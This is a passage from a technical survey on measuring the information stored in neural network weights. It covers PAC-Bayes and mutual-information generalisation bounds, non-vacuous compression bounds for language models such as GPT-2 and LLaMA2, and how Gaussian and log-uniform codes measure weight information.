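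Suppose we limit the information in the weights to 10,000 nats. With 5,000 examples, that is enough to memorise all the noise in the partly wrong labels, so the limit does not rule out overfitting. With 50,000 examples, it is enough to learn the source but covers only about a fifth of the noise. Learning the source takes 2 nats per example in the first case and 0.2 in the second, while memorising the noise takes 0.94 in both.

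The constant H(θ) is a finite limit only if θ takes discrete values. If the source has continuous parameters, more data keep refining our estimates of them. The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so ten times as much data adds about 1.15 nats per parameter. The information needed to learn the source then grows with the logarithm of N, which is still far slower than N. A more serious difficulty is that H(θ) might be enormous for natural images or language. If no realistic training set contains nearly that much information about the source, the bound has little practical use.

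Experiments with transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have measured these quantities. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random strings, where there is nothing to learn except the strings themselves. As the training data grew, the information stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. A network's capacity for memorised information is therefore far smaller than the number of bits in its weights.

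Morris and colleagues also separated a model's information about the source from its information about the particular sample, much like the split of I(w;D) above. For ordinary text, they used a larger model trained on more data to approximate the source. As the sample grew, their models memorised it until they ran out of capacity, then memorised less as they learned general patterns. The models therefore used spare capacity for memorisation when nothing in the loss discouraged it.

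In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, a task with an exact rule. Using random labels, they measured the models' capacity at about 0.785 bits per weight. For the prime 113, random labels for the training set would contain about 43,000 bits, so memorising them would take roughly 55,000 weights. The smallest models that got nearly all the training and test examples right had slightly fewer weights than that. The rule therefore takes less room than the labels, as the scaling argument requires. Some larger models had enough capacity to memorise the labels but generalised without any delay. Song and Ye suggest that the outcome depends on whether training finds the rule before it has time to memorise, which depends on speed as well as on the amount of information.

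### Replacing I(w;D) with a KL divergence

I(w;D) is the average, over training sets, of KL(q(w|D)‖q(w)). Here q(w) is the distribution of weights that results from pooling every possible training set and training run. A single training set is not enough to estimate q(w), so Achille and Soatto replaced it with a distribution p(w) chosen in advance. On average over training sets,

KL(q(w|D)‖p(w)) = I(w;D) + KL(q(w)‖p(w)).

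The extra term is never negative, so the substitute never underestimates the information on average, and it is exact only when p(w) equals q(w). For example, suppose a single weight has a mean of 1 under one training set and −1 under another, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases, and the two sets are equally likely. The weight's value identifies the training set, so I(w;D) is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If p(w) is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the KL divergence is 2.31 nats. Widening p(w) to a standard deviation of 10 raises the divergence to 4.11 nats, although the network and the data are the same. Over a million weights, the excess can easily exceed the information.

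With β = 1, the objective becomes the training loss plus KL(q(w|D)‖p(w)), which variational learning minimises. Bayesian inference treats p(w) as a prior and uses the data to calculate a posterior over the weights. That posterior is usually too hard to calculate for a neural network, so variational learning looks for the closest approximation within a simpler family of distributions. The objective is at least −log p(Y|X), where p(Y|X) is the probability of the training labels averaged over weights drawn from the prior. It exceeds this bound by the KL divergence from q(w|D) to the true posterior, so lowering the objective improves the approximation.

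Hinton and van Camp had minimised the same sum, treating it as a message length. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, made the link explicit by using the bits-back argument to interpret the variational cost as the length of a code. Hinton and van Camp could calculate their cost exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011) introduced a version based on random sampling that works with most networks.

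In their later paper, Achille and colleagues drop the Bayesian interpretation and call p(w) the pre-distribution and q(w|D) the post-distribution. They treat both as choices that define a code for the weights. The penalty also applies to an ordinary network with a single fixed set of weights, because the post-distribution need not approximate a posterior or match the random variation of the training algorithm.

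### Why measure the weights, and what this requires

Achille and colleagues prefer to measure information in the weights because future inputs, and therefore their activations, are not available during training. However, measuring I(x;z) requires no labels, and fresh unlabelled images are often easy to collect. Measuring it on the training inputs can be badly misleading. A network that has memorised random labels for ten classes can map every training image to an output that identifies its label and nothing else. On those images, its final layer is a perfect bottleneck, sufficient and minimal, with 2.30 nats of information about the input, and a network that had learned real classes could give the same result. Only the information in the weights would show that the first network had memorised its labels. Achille and Soatto also argue that limiting the information in the weights leads to invariant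 activations on new inputs.

The argument depends on a prior over sources, because the split between learning and memorising changes with the sources we consider possible. If there is only one possible source, H(θ) is zero. A training algorithm that always arrived at the same correct weights would then have I(w;D) = 0, since its weights would not depend on the sample. If we allow many sources, the same weights carry information about which one generated the data. Harutyunyan and colleagues work with a fixed source, which removes the missing-information term from the decomposition. Achille and Soatto note that the PAC-Bayes derivation does not need a prior over sources.

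The case for information in the weights also depends on the weights being random. If training were deterministic and the inputs and weights were continuous, I(w;D) could be infinite, which is the same problem that affects I(x;z) in a deterministic network. Achille and Soatto solve it by adding noise to the weights, as Goldfeld and colleagues did for activations. Achille and Soatto's objective at least gives a reason for the amount of noise, because more noise lowers the information but raises the training loss. They can also use the noise to control the information without computing I(w;D).

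Finally, describing the weights must take much less information than describing the training labels. Otherwise, as Achille and colleagues acknowledge, the description length alone cannot rule out that the network has memorised every label. For CIFAR-10 the labels take at most 115,000 nats, and the small Inception network has about 1.65 million weights, so the description would have to average well below 0.07 nats per weight. Achille and colleagues say that typical networks are far from meeting this condition, and rely instead on how the description length changes as β varies.

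## The bounds that link weight information to test error

PAC-Bayes bounds put an upper limit on a network's test loss, based on the information needed to describe its weights relative to the number of training examples. David McAllester proved the first of these bounds in the 1990s, and Achille and Soatto use a later version from his *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013).

### The PAC-Bayes bound

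Suppose every loss lies between 0 and 1, as it does when a wrong label costs 1 and a right one costs 0. Before seeing any data, we choose a pre-distribution p(w), a multiplier β above 1/2 and a small failure probability δ. We then draw N independent training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every post-distribution q(w|D) satisfies

test loss ≤ [training loss + (β/N)(KL + log(1/δ))] / (1 − 1/(2β)),

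where KL stands for KL(q(w|D)‖p(w)). Both losses are means per example, averaged over weights drawn from q(w|D). The guarantee therefore applies to a network that draws new weights for each prediction. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and δ is the chance of drawing a training set so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails.

The bound holds for all post-distributions at once, so training can choose q(w|D) from the data in any way. It also doesn't assume that p(w) is correct. A poor choice of p(w) makes the KL divergence large and the bound weak, but the bound still holds.

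Multiplying the bracket by N gives the total training loss plus β times the KL divergence, plus a constant. This is the objective that Achille and Soatto had already reached through the information bottleneck, so a network trained on it is minimising an upper limit on its own test loss. (Readers who check the original should note that Achille and colleagues define the training loss as a sum over examples but use the same symbol in this bound, where it has to be a mean.)

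Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the bound doesn't apply to it directly. McAllester caps the loss at some value L_max, which multiplies the KL and log(1/δ) terms by L_max. Achille and Soatto suggest capping it at the loss of a uniform guess, which is 2.30 nats for ten classes.

Suppose a network has 50,000 training examples, a training error of 2% and a KL divergence of 5,000 nats. With β = 1 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on its test error is 2 × (0.02 + 0.1 + 0.00006), or about 24%, compared with 90% for guessing among ten classes. The table shows how the bound changes with the KL divergence and β.

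| KL divergence | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 nats | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| 500 nats | 0.060 | 0.053 | 0.078 |
| 5,000 nats | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 115,000 nats (the cost of storing every ten-class label) | 4.6 | 6.2 | 12.8 |

A larger β reduces the factor in front of the training loss, which is 2 at β = 1 and 10/9 at β = 5, but it increases the penalty on information. McAllester sees no reason to go above 10, where the factor is already 20/19. We have to fix β before seeing the data, but we can try k different values if we replace log(1/δ) with log(k/δ), which loosens the bound only very slightly.

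The last row is vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 1. With no training errors, the best choice is β = 1, and the bound is then about twice the KL divergence per example. For ten classes, it is below the 0.9 error rate of random guessing only if the KL divergence is below 0.45 nats per example, or 22,500 nats here. Storing random labels takes 2.30 nats per label for ten classes and 0.69 for two, so in both cases the bound is above 1 for any network whose weights take as many nats to describe as random labels.

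### Why the KL divergence appears

Training may choose weights that happen to do better on the training set than on new data. McAllester's proof starts with weights drawn from p(w), then works out how much the bound loosens when they are drawn from q(w|D) instead. In slightly simplified form, the proof has four steps.

1. Give each setting of the weights a score, s(w) = (N/β)[(1 − 1/(2β)) × test loss − training loss]. The score is high when the training set makes w look better than it is. For any w chosen in advance, the average of e^s(w) over training sets is at most 1. This follows because the examples are independent and each loss lies between 0 and 1.
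2. The pre-distribution doesn't depend on the data, so the average is still at most 1 if we also average over weights drawn from p(w). A non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, we draw a training set for which the average of e^s(w) under p(w) is at most 1/δ.
3. For any q(w|D), the average score under q(w|D) is at most KL plus the logarithm of the average of e^s(w) under p(w). This step is the *change of measure*. Combined with step 2, it limits the average score under q(w|D) to KL + log(1/δ).
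4. Writing out the score and rearranging gives the bound.

The third step takes one line to prove. The average of e^s under p equals the average of (p/q)e^s under q, and the logarithm of that average is at least the average of the logarithm, which is the average score under q minus the KL divergence. Training can raise the average score by concentrating q on weights with high scores, but such weights are rare under p(w), so this also raises the KL divergence.

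If p(w) is spread evenly over M networks and training selects one of them, the KL divergence is log M. The exponential bound that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured for activations has the same penalty for choosing among M classifiers. PAC-Bayes requires only p(w) to be fixed in advance, which is always possible, whereas the conjectured bound requires this of the network's grouping of inputs.

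### The best pre-distribution

Another version of the bound, for averages over training sets, replaces the losses and the KL divergence with their averages and drops the log(1/δ) term. For a given training algorithm, only the average KL divergence in this version depends on the pre-distribution p(w), so the best p(w) is the one that minimises that average.

The average KL divergence exceeds I(w;D) by KL(q(w)‖p(w)), where q(w) is the average of q(w|D) over training sets. To see why, split the logarithm inside the KL divergence:

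log [q(w|D)/p(w)] = log [q(w|D)/q(w)] + log [q(w)/p(w)].

The first term on the right becomes I(w;D) when averaged over training sets and the weights each one produces, and the second becomes KL(q(w)‖p(w)). Only the second depends on p(w), and it falls to its minimum of zero when p(w) = q(w). The best pre-distribution is therefore q(w) for every value of β, which makes the average KL divergence equal to I(w;D).

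McAllester credits the observation to John Langford. In the resulting bound, the KL divergence compares each post-distribution with the average over training sets, so it measures how much the trained weights vary from one training set to another. Achille and Soatto conclude that the information bottleneck on the weights is the special case of PAC-Bayes with the sharpest bound.

The distribution q(w) is a legitimate pre-distribution because it depends on the source of the data and the algorithm but not on the particular sample. Achille and Soatto suggest approximating it by training many times and recording the variation of each weight separately. In their main model they instead assume a log-uniform pre-distribution, under which a weight is as likely to fall between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1. This distribution has infinite total probability, so the KL divergence is defined only up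 to an arbitrary constant. The constant doesn't affect which weights minimise the objective, but, as they acknowledge, it makes the bound on test error vacuous. The theorem therefore supports the form of their objective but doesn't provide a useful numerical bound for the networks they trained with it.

For a fixed p(w), McAllester also gives the post-distribution that minimises the bound. Its density is proportional to p(w) exp(−N × training loss/β), so each additional training mistake multiplies the probability of a weight setting by e^(−1/β). On average over training sets, the test loss of weights drawn from this distribution is at most the training loss divided by 1 − 2/β, for any β above 2. With β = 10 and an average training error of 2%, the average test error is at most 2.5%. This result has no KL term because, for this distribution, the generalisation gap itself limits the relevant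 KL divergence. Achille and colleagues point out that sampling from this distribution is impractical for a real deep network.

### A bound on the average gap

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, bounded the generalisation gap using I(w;D) directly. For losses between 0 and 1,

|average generalisation gap| ≤ √(I(w;D)/(2N)).

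The average is over training sets and over any randomness in training. Xu and Raginsky built on work by Daniel Russo and James Zou, who had considered only a finite set of possible models.

A change of measure proves this bound too. I(w;D) is the KL divergence from the true joint distribution of weights and data to one in which the two are independent. Under the second distribution, the gap averages zero and its typical size is at most about 1/(2√N). For any λ > 0, the change of measure then gives average gap ≤ I(w;D)/λ + λ/(8N). Choosing λ = √(8N·I(w;D)) minimises the right-hand side and gives the bound √(I(w;D)/(2N)).

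With 50,000 examples and 5,000 nats, Xu and Raginsky's formula limits the average gap to at most 0.22. Adding a training error of 0.02 gives a bound of 0.24 on test error, the same as the PAC-Bayes bound. With 500 nats, Xu and Raginsky's formula bounds test error at 0.09, and PAC-Bayes bounds it at 0.05 with β = 2. PAC-Bayes does better here because its information term shrinks as 1/N, while the square root in Xu and Raginsky's formula shrinks only as 1/√N, though PAC-Bayes also multiplies the training loss. To guarantee an average gap of at most 0.1, Xu and Raginsky's formula requires I(w;D) to be at most 0.02 nats per example.

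The bound is vacuous when I(w;D) is infinite, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes for deterministic training with continuous weights and data. Rounding the weights limits the information to the number of bits used to store them, but rounding alone doesn't help much. For the small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues, at 32 bits per weight, the bound on the gap would be about 19.

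*The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) restates a bound from earlier work that can stay finite even when I(w;D) is infinite. It replaces √(I(w;D)/(2N)) with the average, over the training examples, of √(I/2), where I is the information that the weights hold about a single example. This is never larger than the original bound and can be far smaller. For example, if training returns the mean of 50,000 numbers drawn from a bell curve, I(w;D) is infinite because the mean is a deterministic function of the data. But each number barely affects the mean, which holds only about 0.00001 nats of information about it. The refined bound therefore limits the average gap to about 0.002 for any loss between 0 and 1. A related approach uses conditional mutual information (CMI), which is always finite.

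### Averages and guarantees for one training set

A bound on the average gap between training and test error does not rule out a large gap on some training sets. Suppose an algorithm usually ignores its data and returns the same fixed weights, but memorises every label for one training set in a hundred. With 50,000 random ten-class labels, I(w;D) is about 1,150 nats. Xu and Raginsky's bound then limits the average gap to 11 percentage points, and the true average is about 0.9 points. On the training sets that the algorithm memorises, however, the gap is 90 points.

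The PAC-Bayes bound uses the KL divergence for the training set actually drawn, which would be small for ordinary training sets and enormous for unlucky ones. I(w;D) is an average of such divergences, so it can be small even when a few of them are very large.

Xu and Raginsky also show how many examples are enough to turn a limit on I(w;D) into a guarantee for most training sets. For losses between 0 and 1, (2/α²)(I(w;D)/δ + log(2/δ)) examples keep the gap within α with probability at least 1 − δ. If I(w;D) is 100 nats, 5,000 examples are enough to keep the average gap within 0.1, but keeping the gap within 0.1 with 95% probability requires about 400,000 under this bound. The number of examples grows quickly as δ shrinks because the information is divided by δ. In the PAC-Bayes bound, δ appears only inside a logarithm, which grows by just 3.9 nats when the failure probability falls from 5%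 to 0.1%.

For most training sets, the PAC-Bayes guarantee holds on average over weights drawn from q(w|D), but it does not necessarily hold for every network drawn this way.

### How close the bounds come for real networks

A PAC-Bayes bound is worth computing because it limits a network's test error using only the training data and the information in the weights, so a tight bound would help explain why the network generalises. The bound is not needed to measure how well the network performs, since fresh test data is enough for that. With 10,000 fresh test images, a standard calculation shows with 95% confidence that the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error.

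For years such bounds were vacuous for networks of practical size. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. They used Gaussian distributions for the weights and estimated the information content of solutions close to the initial weights, as Bernstein and Yue describe in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021). In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues trained image classifiers in a randomly chosen subspace with far fewer dimensions than the network had weights, then rounded and compressed the result. According to their next paper, the resulting bounds were the tightest then available for modern image networks on large datasets.

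In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues applied compression bounds to language models. If a network fits in a file of C bits, we can choose a prior distribution that gives it a probability of roughly 2^(−C). The KL divergence for that network is then about 0.69C nats, and its weights don't need to be random. The loss was the number of bits needed to encode each token, which is a word or piece of a word. To keep the loss bounded, they mixed the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing. They treated whole documents as the independent examples.

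Their method, SubLoRA, starts from random weights that a short seed can reproduce. Training can change these weights only through small matrices, whose entries come from an even shorter list of numbers, so only the seed and the compressed list need storing. They trained versions of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, on the OpenWebText collection. All figures are in bits per token.

| Training method | Bound on test loss | Loss on held-out text |
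|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Small matrices only (LoRA) | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The SubLoRA bound is non-vacuous and only 1.6 bits above the loss on held-out text. But the model is poor and often writes ungrammatical sentences, and its next-token error rate is only guaranteed to be at most 96.41%. The ordinary model is far better, though its bound is vacuous.

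Lotfi and colleagues also report that larger models have better bounds. The improvement is slight, from 12.12 bits at 124 million weights to 12.01 at 849 million, and the bound on the error rate doesn't improve. When they shuffled the tokens within each sequence, the bounds became worse, as one would expect if the bounds depend on structure that the model can store in few bits.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, obtained bounds for models that people use. They counted tokens instead of documents as examples, which makes N far larger, and used an inequality that allows each token to depend on those before it. The models therefore needed much less compression, and rounding the weights after training was enough.

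| Model, after rounding | Text | Bound, bits per token | Bound on next-token error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | OpenWebText, 9 billion tokens | 7.61 | 74.82% |
| GPT-2, 774 million | OpenWebText | 10.47 | 89.50% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | Amber, 1.2 trillion tokens | 4.28 | 47.50% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | Amber | 6.39 | 58.26% |

At 2 bits per weight, the smaller LLaMA2 model takes about 14 billion bits, or 0.012 bits per token of text. This easily meets the condition that the weights take much less information to describe than the labels, which here are the next tokens. Achille and colleagues considered typical networks far from meeting it, but they were writing about image classifiers with many weights per example, whereas this model has about 170 tokens per weight. The 70-billion-weight model has a lower training loss but a worse bound, because ten times as many bits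 make the information term about three times as large.

To interpret the bound of 7.6 bits, Lotfi and colleagues calculated the same bound for Markov chains, which predict each token from counts of short sequences. The best chain used one previous token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. A chain using four previous tokens had a bound of 22.4 bits because it stored so many counts. GPT-2, when also limited to four previous tokens, had a bound of 7.9 bits. Its guarantee therefore reflects more than word frequencies and common pairs.

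These bounds limit the average loss when new next tokens follow the same contexts that appear in the evaluated text, so they don't cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens could follow most contexts, so a model can't do well by remembering which one did. They also found a 97.9% correlation between an estimate of the bounded quantity and accuracy on other tasks, but they compared GPT-2 models of different sizes, where almost anything that improves with size would correlate with accuracy. The lack of coverage for new contexts matters less for designing antibodies, where biologists start from known sequences and change individual amino acids. For antibodies, a model with 94 million weights had a bound of 1.62 bits per amino acid, compared with 4.86 for guessing.

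Another complication with the LLaMA2 results is that Lotfi and colleagues didn't know what text Meta had used for training. The bounds hold whether or not that text included Amber. But if it didn't, the loss on Amber is already a test loss, so the information term only weakens the guarantee, and the result doesn't help to explain how the model avoided overfitting.

### From the compressed network to the original

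All these guarantees apply to a compressed or randomised network, and the original may behave differently. If the two networks predict different labels on a share d of new inputs, their error rates differ by at most d. We can estimate d without knowing the correct labels, but we need fresh inputs. Agreement on the training inputs isn't enough, because the original may have memorised those examples using detail in its weights that compression removed.

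How informative the guarantee is therefore depends on how the compressed network was made. A 2-bit version of LLaMA2 is a copy of the original with rounded weights that still writes good text, so its bound is some evidence about the original. SubLoRA produces a separate model, trained under tight restrictions, whose loss on held-out text is more than twice that of the ordinary GPT-2. Its bound proves that a transformer can learn something general from OpenWebText while storing little information, but it doesn't explain why the ordinary model is so much better.

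Similarly, a bound on the average error of randomised networks does not directly bound the error of the original network. If the average error over weights drawn from q(w|D) is at most 24%, then at least half the draws have an error of 48% or less. But the original network is usually at the centre of q(w|D), and with 1.65 million weights and noise of standard deviation 0.01 on each, almost every draw lies about 13 units from the centre in weight space. The draws could all perform well while the original network performed badly, although this seems unlikely if the loss changes smoothly.

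Bernstein and Yue consider all the weight settings that fit the training labels perfectly. If p(w) gives these settings a total probability of P, then p(w) restricted to them has a KL divergence of log(1/P) from the original p(w). With 50,000 examples, P = e^(−5,000) and δ = 0.05, their version of the theorem limits the average test error of these settings to about 10%. At most a fifth of them can then have an error above 50%. Poor solutions are therefore rare, and an ordinary training algorithm will find a good one if the solutions it reaches are fairly typical. They calculated the bound for infinitely wide networks with two classes and found that it was non-vacuous and correlated with the test performance of wide finite ones. But the theorem doesn't establish that gradient descent finds typical solutions.

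### Sufficient, but not shown to be necessary

All these bounds show that low information in the weights is sufficient for a small generalisation gap, but not that it is necessary. Among the GPT-2 models, the ordinary one has the lowest loss on held-out text but also the worst bound, so ranking the models by their bounds would place it last.

A bound can be large for two reasons. The description of the weights may be much longer than necessary, in which case a better compression method or pre-distribution would reduce the bound. This may mostly explain the 70.76 bits for ordinary GPT-2, since a compressed file gives only an upper limit on the information. Or the network may hold a lot of information that does not harm its performance on new data. For example, the mean of 50,000 numbers has infinite I(w;D) but almost no generalisation gap. Showing that low information is necessary for a small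 gap would require a lower limit on the gap that rises with the information in the weights.

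## How information in a fixed set of weights is measured

Training produces one particular set of weights, and the KL divergence from a single point to any continuous pre-distribution is infinite. The mutual information I(w;D), which averages over training sets, can also be infinite if training is deterministic. Achille and colleagues instead measure how many nats it takes to describe the weights precisely enough to keep the training loss low.

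### Precision that adds information but little accuracy

Suppose we draw a dataset D of N numbers from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ and estimate the distribution's mean by their average, w, which is the model's only weight. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, showed that the generalisation gap under squared error is exactly 2σ²/N, even though the mutual information I(w;D) between the weight and the data is infinite. With σ = 1 and N = 100, the gap is 0.02.

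Now add Gaussian noise of variance τ² to the average before releasing it. The average varies between training sets with variance σ²/N, so the released value has variance σ²/N + τ². For someone who knows the data, only the τ² remains. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so

I(w;D) = ½ log(1 + σ²/(Nτ²)).

| Noise τ | I(w;D) | Typical error of the estimate | Generalisation gap |
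|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 nats | 0.141 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 nats | 0.100 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 4.6 nats | 0.100 | 0.02 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.100 | 0.02 |

The noise raises the training and test losses equally, so the gap between them stays the same. Below τ = 0.01, each tenfold reduction in noise adds another 2.3 nats of information but barely improves accuracy, because the extra decimal places reflect only chance details of the sample.

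To get a finite value for a network, we have to decide how much noise to add and to which weights. *On Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information For Generalization* (2022) explains that retraining with different random seeds can't replace this choice, because each training set gives its own collection of isolated points in weight space, and the collections for different training sets don't match. The paper proposes adding noise to the final weights in different amounts, because some weights can change a lot with little effect on the loss.

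### Information as a code length

Achille and colleagues use the effect on the loss to decide how much noise each weight should get. If changing a weight leaves the loss the same, we can store that weight roughly or replace it with a random number. If a slight change raises the loss sharply, we have to store it precisely. For a given training set, pre-distribution p(w) and multiplier β, they choose the post-distribution q(w|D) that minimises

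expected training loss + β KL(q(w|D)‖p(w)).

The KL divergence at the minimum is the information in the weights at level β. Achille and Soatto's training objective has the same form, but we can apply it to a network that is already trained by centring q(w|D) on the trained weights and adjusting only the noise around them. A higher β gives a rougher and shorter description of the weights.

Achille and colleagues avoid the words "prior" and "posterior" because these suggest beliefs about the weights. After training we know the weights exactly, so a Bayesian posterior over them would be a single point. The post-distribution has spread only because we choose to describe the weights imprecisely.

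Achille and Soatto compare the choice of code to the choice of a unit of measurement. The comparison understates how much the choice of code matters, because changing the code can change which of two networks holds more information, while changing units never changes which of two objects is longer.

### The Gaussian case

The information has an explicit formula if both distributions are Gaussian. Here, p(w) has mean zero and standard deviation λ for each of the k weights, and q(w|D) has covariance Σ and is centred on a minimum w* of the training loss.

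1. The slope of the loss is zero at a minimum, so a little noise raises the expected loss by about ½ tr(HΣ). Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.
2. The KL divergence is ½[‖w*‖²/λ² + tr(Σ)/λ² − k + k log λ² − log|Σ|], where |Σ| is the determinant of Σ.
3. Setting the derivative with respect to Σ to zero gives H + βI/λ² = βΣ⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The best covariance is therefore Σ = β(H + βI/λ²)⁻¹.

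Achille and colleagues give the answer as (β/2)(H + βI/(2λ²))⁻¹, because they leave out the ½ when they expand the loss in the first step. The two formulas agree if their H is half the Hessian. The discrepancy changes the information by at most 0.35 nats per weight.

The table works through a single weight with w* = 0.5, λ = 1 and β = 1.

| Curvature H | Standard deviation of the noise | Added training loss | Information |
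|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 nats |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.22 nats |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.94 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 4.23 nats |

Raising β to 10 in the third row increases the noise to 0.30 and lowers the information to 0.87 nats, but the added loss rises to 4.5. A weight with no effect on the loss still contains 0.13 nats of information, because we centred its post-distribution on 0.5 and the pre-distribution on zero.

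The third row also gives the best amount of noise to add to the average of 100 numbers. If the loss on each number x is ½(x − w)², each number adds 1 to the curvature, so H is 100. With β = 1, the best noise is then 0.10, which is also the sampling error of the average. The definition therefore leaves out roughly the decimal places that add information without improving accuracy.

For many weights, let h₁, …, h_k be the eigenvalues of H, which are the curvatures of the loss along k perpendicular directions. Writing r_i = λ²h_i/β, we can rearrange the information as

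‖w*‖²/(2λ²) + ½ Σ [log(1 + r_i) − r_i/(1 + r_i)].

The logarithms add up to log|I + λ²H/β|, which is how the log-determinant of the Hessian enters the formula. A flat direction with r = 0.01 adds 0.00002 nats, while a sharp one with r = 1,000,000 adds 6.4. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* that most directions in a trained deep network are flat and only a few are sharp. The curvature part of the description can therefore be short even with millions of weights.

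The Fisher information matrix can replace the Hessian. We calculate it using labels drawn from the network's own predictions instead of the true ones. The matrix averages over inputs, so we multiply it by N for the total loss. The two matrices are close when the network predicts nearly all its training examples correctly. The Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the formula also works where the training loss is not quite at a minimum.

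Achille and colleagues tracked the log-determinant of the Fisher matrix while a three-layer network learned to separate two classes of points in a plane. The log-determinant grew as the boundary between the classes became more complex, with small bumps when the network learned a new feature. They also trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on subsets of the CIFAR-10 classes, and the trace of the Fisher matrix was lower with fewer classes. Both results fit the idea that the matrix measures what the network has learned, but the second is weaker evidence because the trace is not the log-determinant and a subset with fewer classes also has fewer images.

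### Flat minima have short descriptions

At a flat minimum, we can round the weights coarsely without raising the loss much. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber used this in 1997 to argue that flat minima should generalise better. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) traces the argument to the minimum description length principle, which Hinton and van Camp had already applied to weights. In the Gaussian formula, making a sharp direction a hundred times flatter reduces the information in the weights by about 2.3 nats. The PAC-Bayes bound on test loss also falls if the training loss and the size of the weights stay the same.

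Achille and Soatto had derived a similar result in 2018 with a different code. They multiplied each weight by random noise with mean 1, so large weights received proportionally more noise than small ones. They chose the log-uniform pre-distribution because it treats all scales alike and closely matches the weights of trained networks. The information is then

−½ Σ log α_i + C,

where α_i is approximately the variance of the relative noise on weight i, and C is a constant. Noise of about 10% gives 2.3 nats per weight before adding C, and noise of about 1% gives 4.6. They proved that this quantity is at most k/2 times the sum of log ‖w*‖², the logarithm of the trace of the Hessian, and a term that depends only on k and β. A flat minimum with weights of moderate size therefore has low information.

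### How much the value depends on the code

Even with a Gaussian code, the information depends heavily on λ, the width of the pre-distribution. Take a network with 1.65 million weights, the size of the small Inception network, and suppose that 1,000 directions have r = 1,000,000 and the rest have r = 0.01 when λ equals the typical size of a weight. (These values of r are invented.) With β fixed, the information is:

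| Width λ of the pre-distribution | Cost of the weights' size | Cost of the curvature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size of a weight | 825,000 nats | 6,000 nats | 831,000 nats |
| 5 times larger | 33,000 nats | 27,000 nats | 60,000 nats |
| 10 times larger | 8,000 nats | 168,000 nats | 176,000 nats |

The network, its data and its loss are the same in every row. Only the middle value is below the 115,000 nats needed to store random labels for CIFAR-10. We could reduce the first value by centring p(w) on the random initial weights, because only the distance the weights moved during training would then count. The PAC-Bayes guarantee would still hold, since the initial weights don't depend on the data. Dziugaite and Roy also used a Gaussian pre-distribution not centred on zero to obtain their non-vacuous bounds.

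The log-uniform distribution has no width to choose, but its total probability is infinite, which leaves the constant C arbitrary. Suppose we make it proper by allowing only weights with magnitudes between 10⁻⁶ and 1. Extending the range down to 10⁻¹² then adds about 0.69 nats per weight to the measured information, or more than a million nats for this network, although no weight has changed. The arbitrary constant makes Achille and Soatto's bound on test error vacuous. To avoid it, they point to work by Neklyudov and colleagues that uses a proper log-uniform distribution. The Gaussian code has the same problem when λ grows without limit, because log λ diverges.

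Achille and colleagues rely on how the information in one network changes with β, and adding an arbitrary constant does not affect that change. But a constant added for each weight does affect comparisons between networks of different sizes, which the information was meant to make better than parameter counts do.

Achille and colleagues tested how far a Gaussian code can exceed Shannon information, using a toy model that estimates the mean of 100 numbers. Different values of its one parameter gave the same estimate but had different curvatures. They report about 4 nats of Shannon information, against 4,000 to 5,000 for the best Gaussian code. Theory predicts a difference in this direction, because the average code length can't be below I(w;D), but the size of the difference is hard to explain. With the best Gaussian pre-distribution, one parameter takes 4,000 nats only if we specify it to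 more than 1,700 decimal places, so the reported figure doesn't reliably measure the difference.

The main term in Bernstein and Yue's bound is log(1/P), where P is the probability that a network drawn from p(w) fits every training label. They also interpret this term as a code length. To encode a solution, we draw networks until one fits, then store the random seed and the number of draws. That number is about 1/P, so storing it takes a code of length about log(1/P). This measures how rare solutions are, but it gives the same value to a solution that generalises well and one that generalises badly.

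### Rescaling the weights without changing the function

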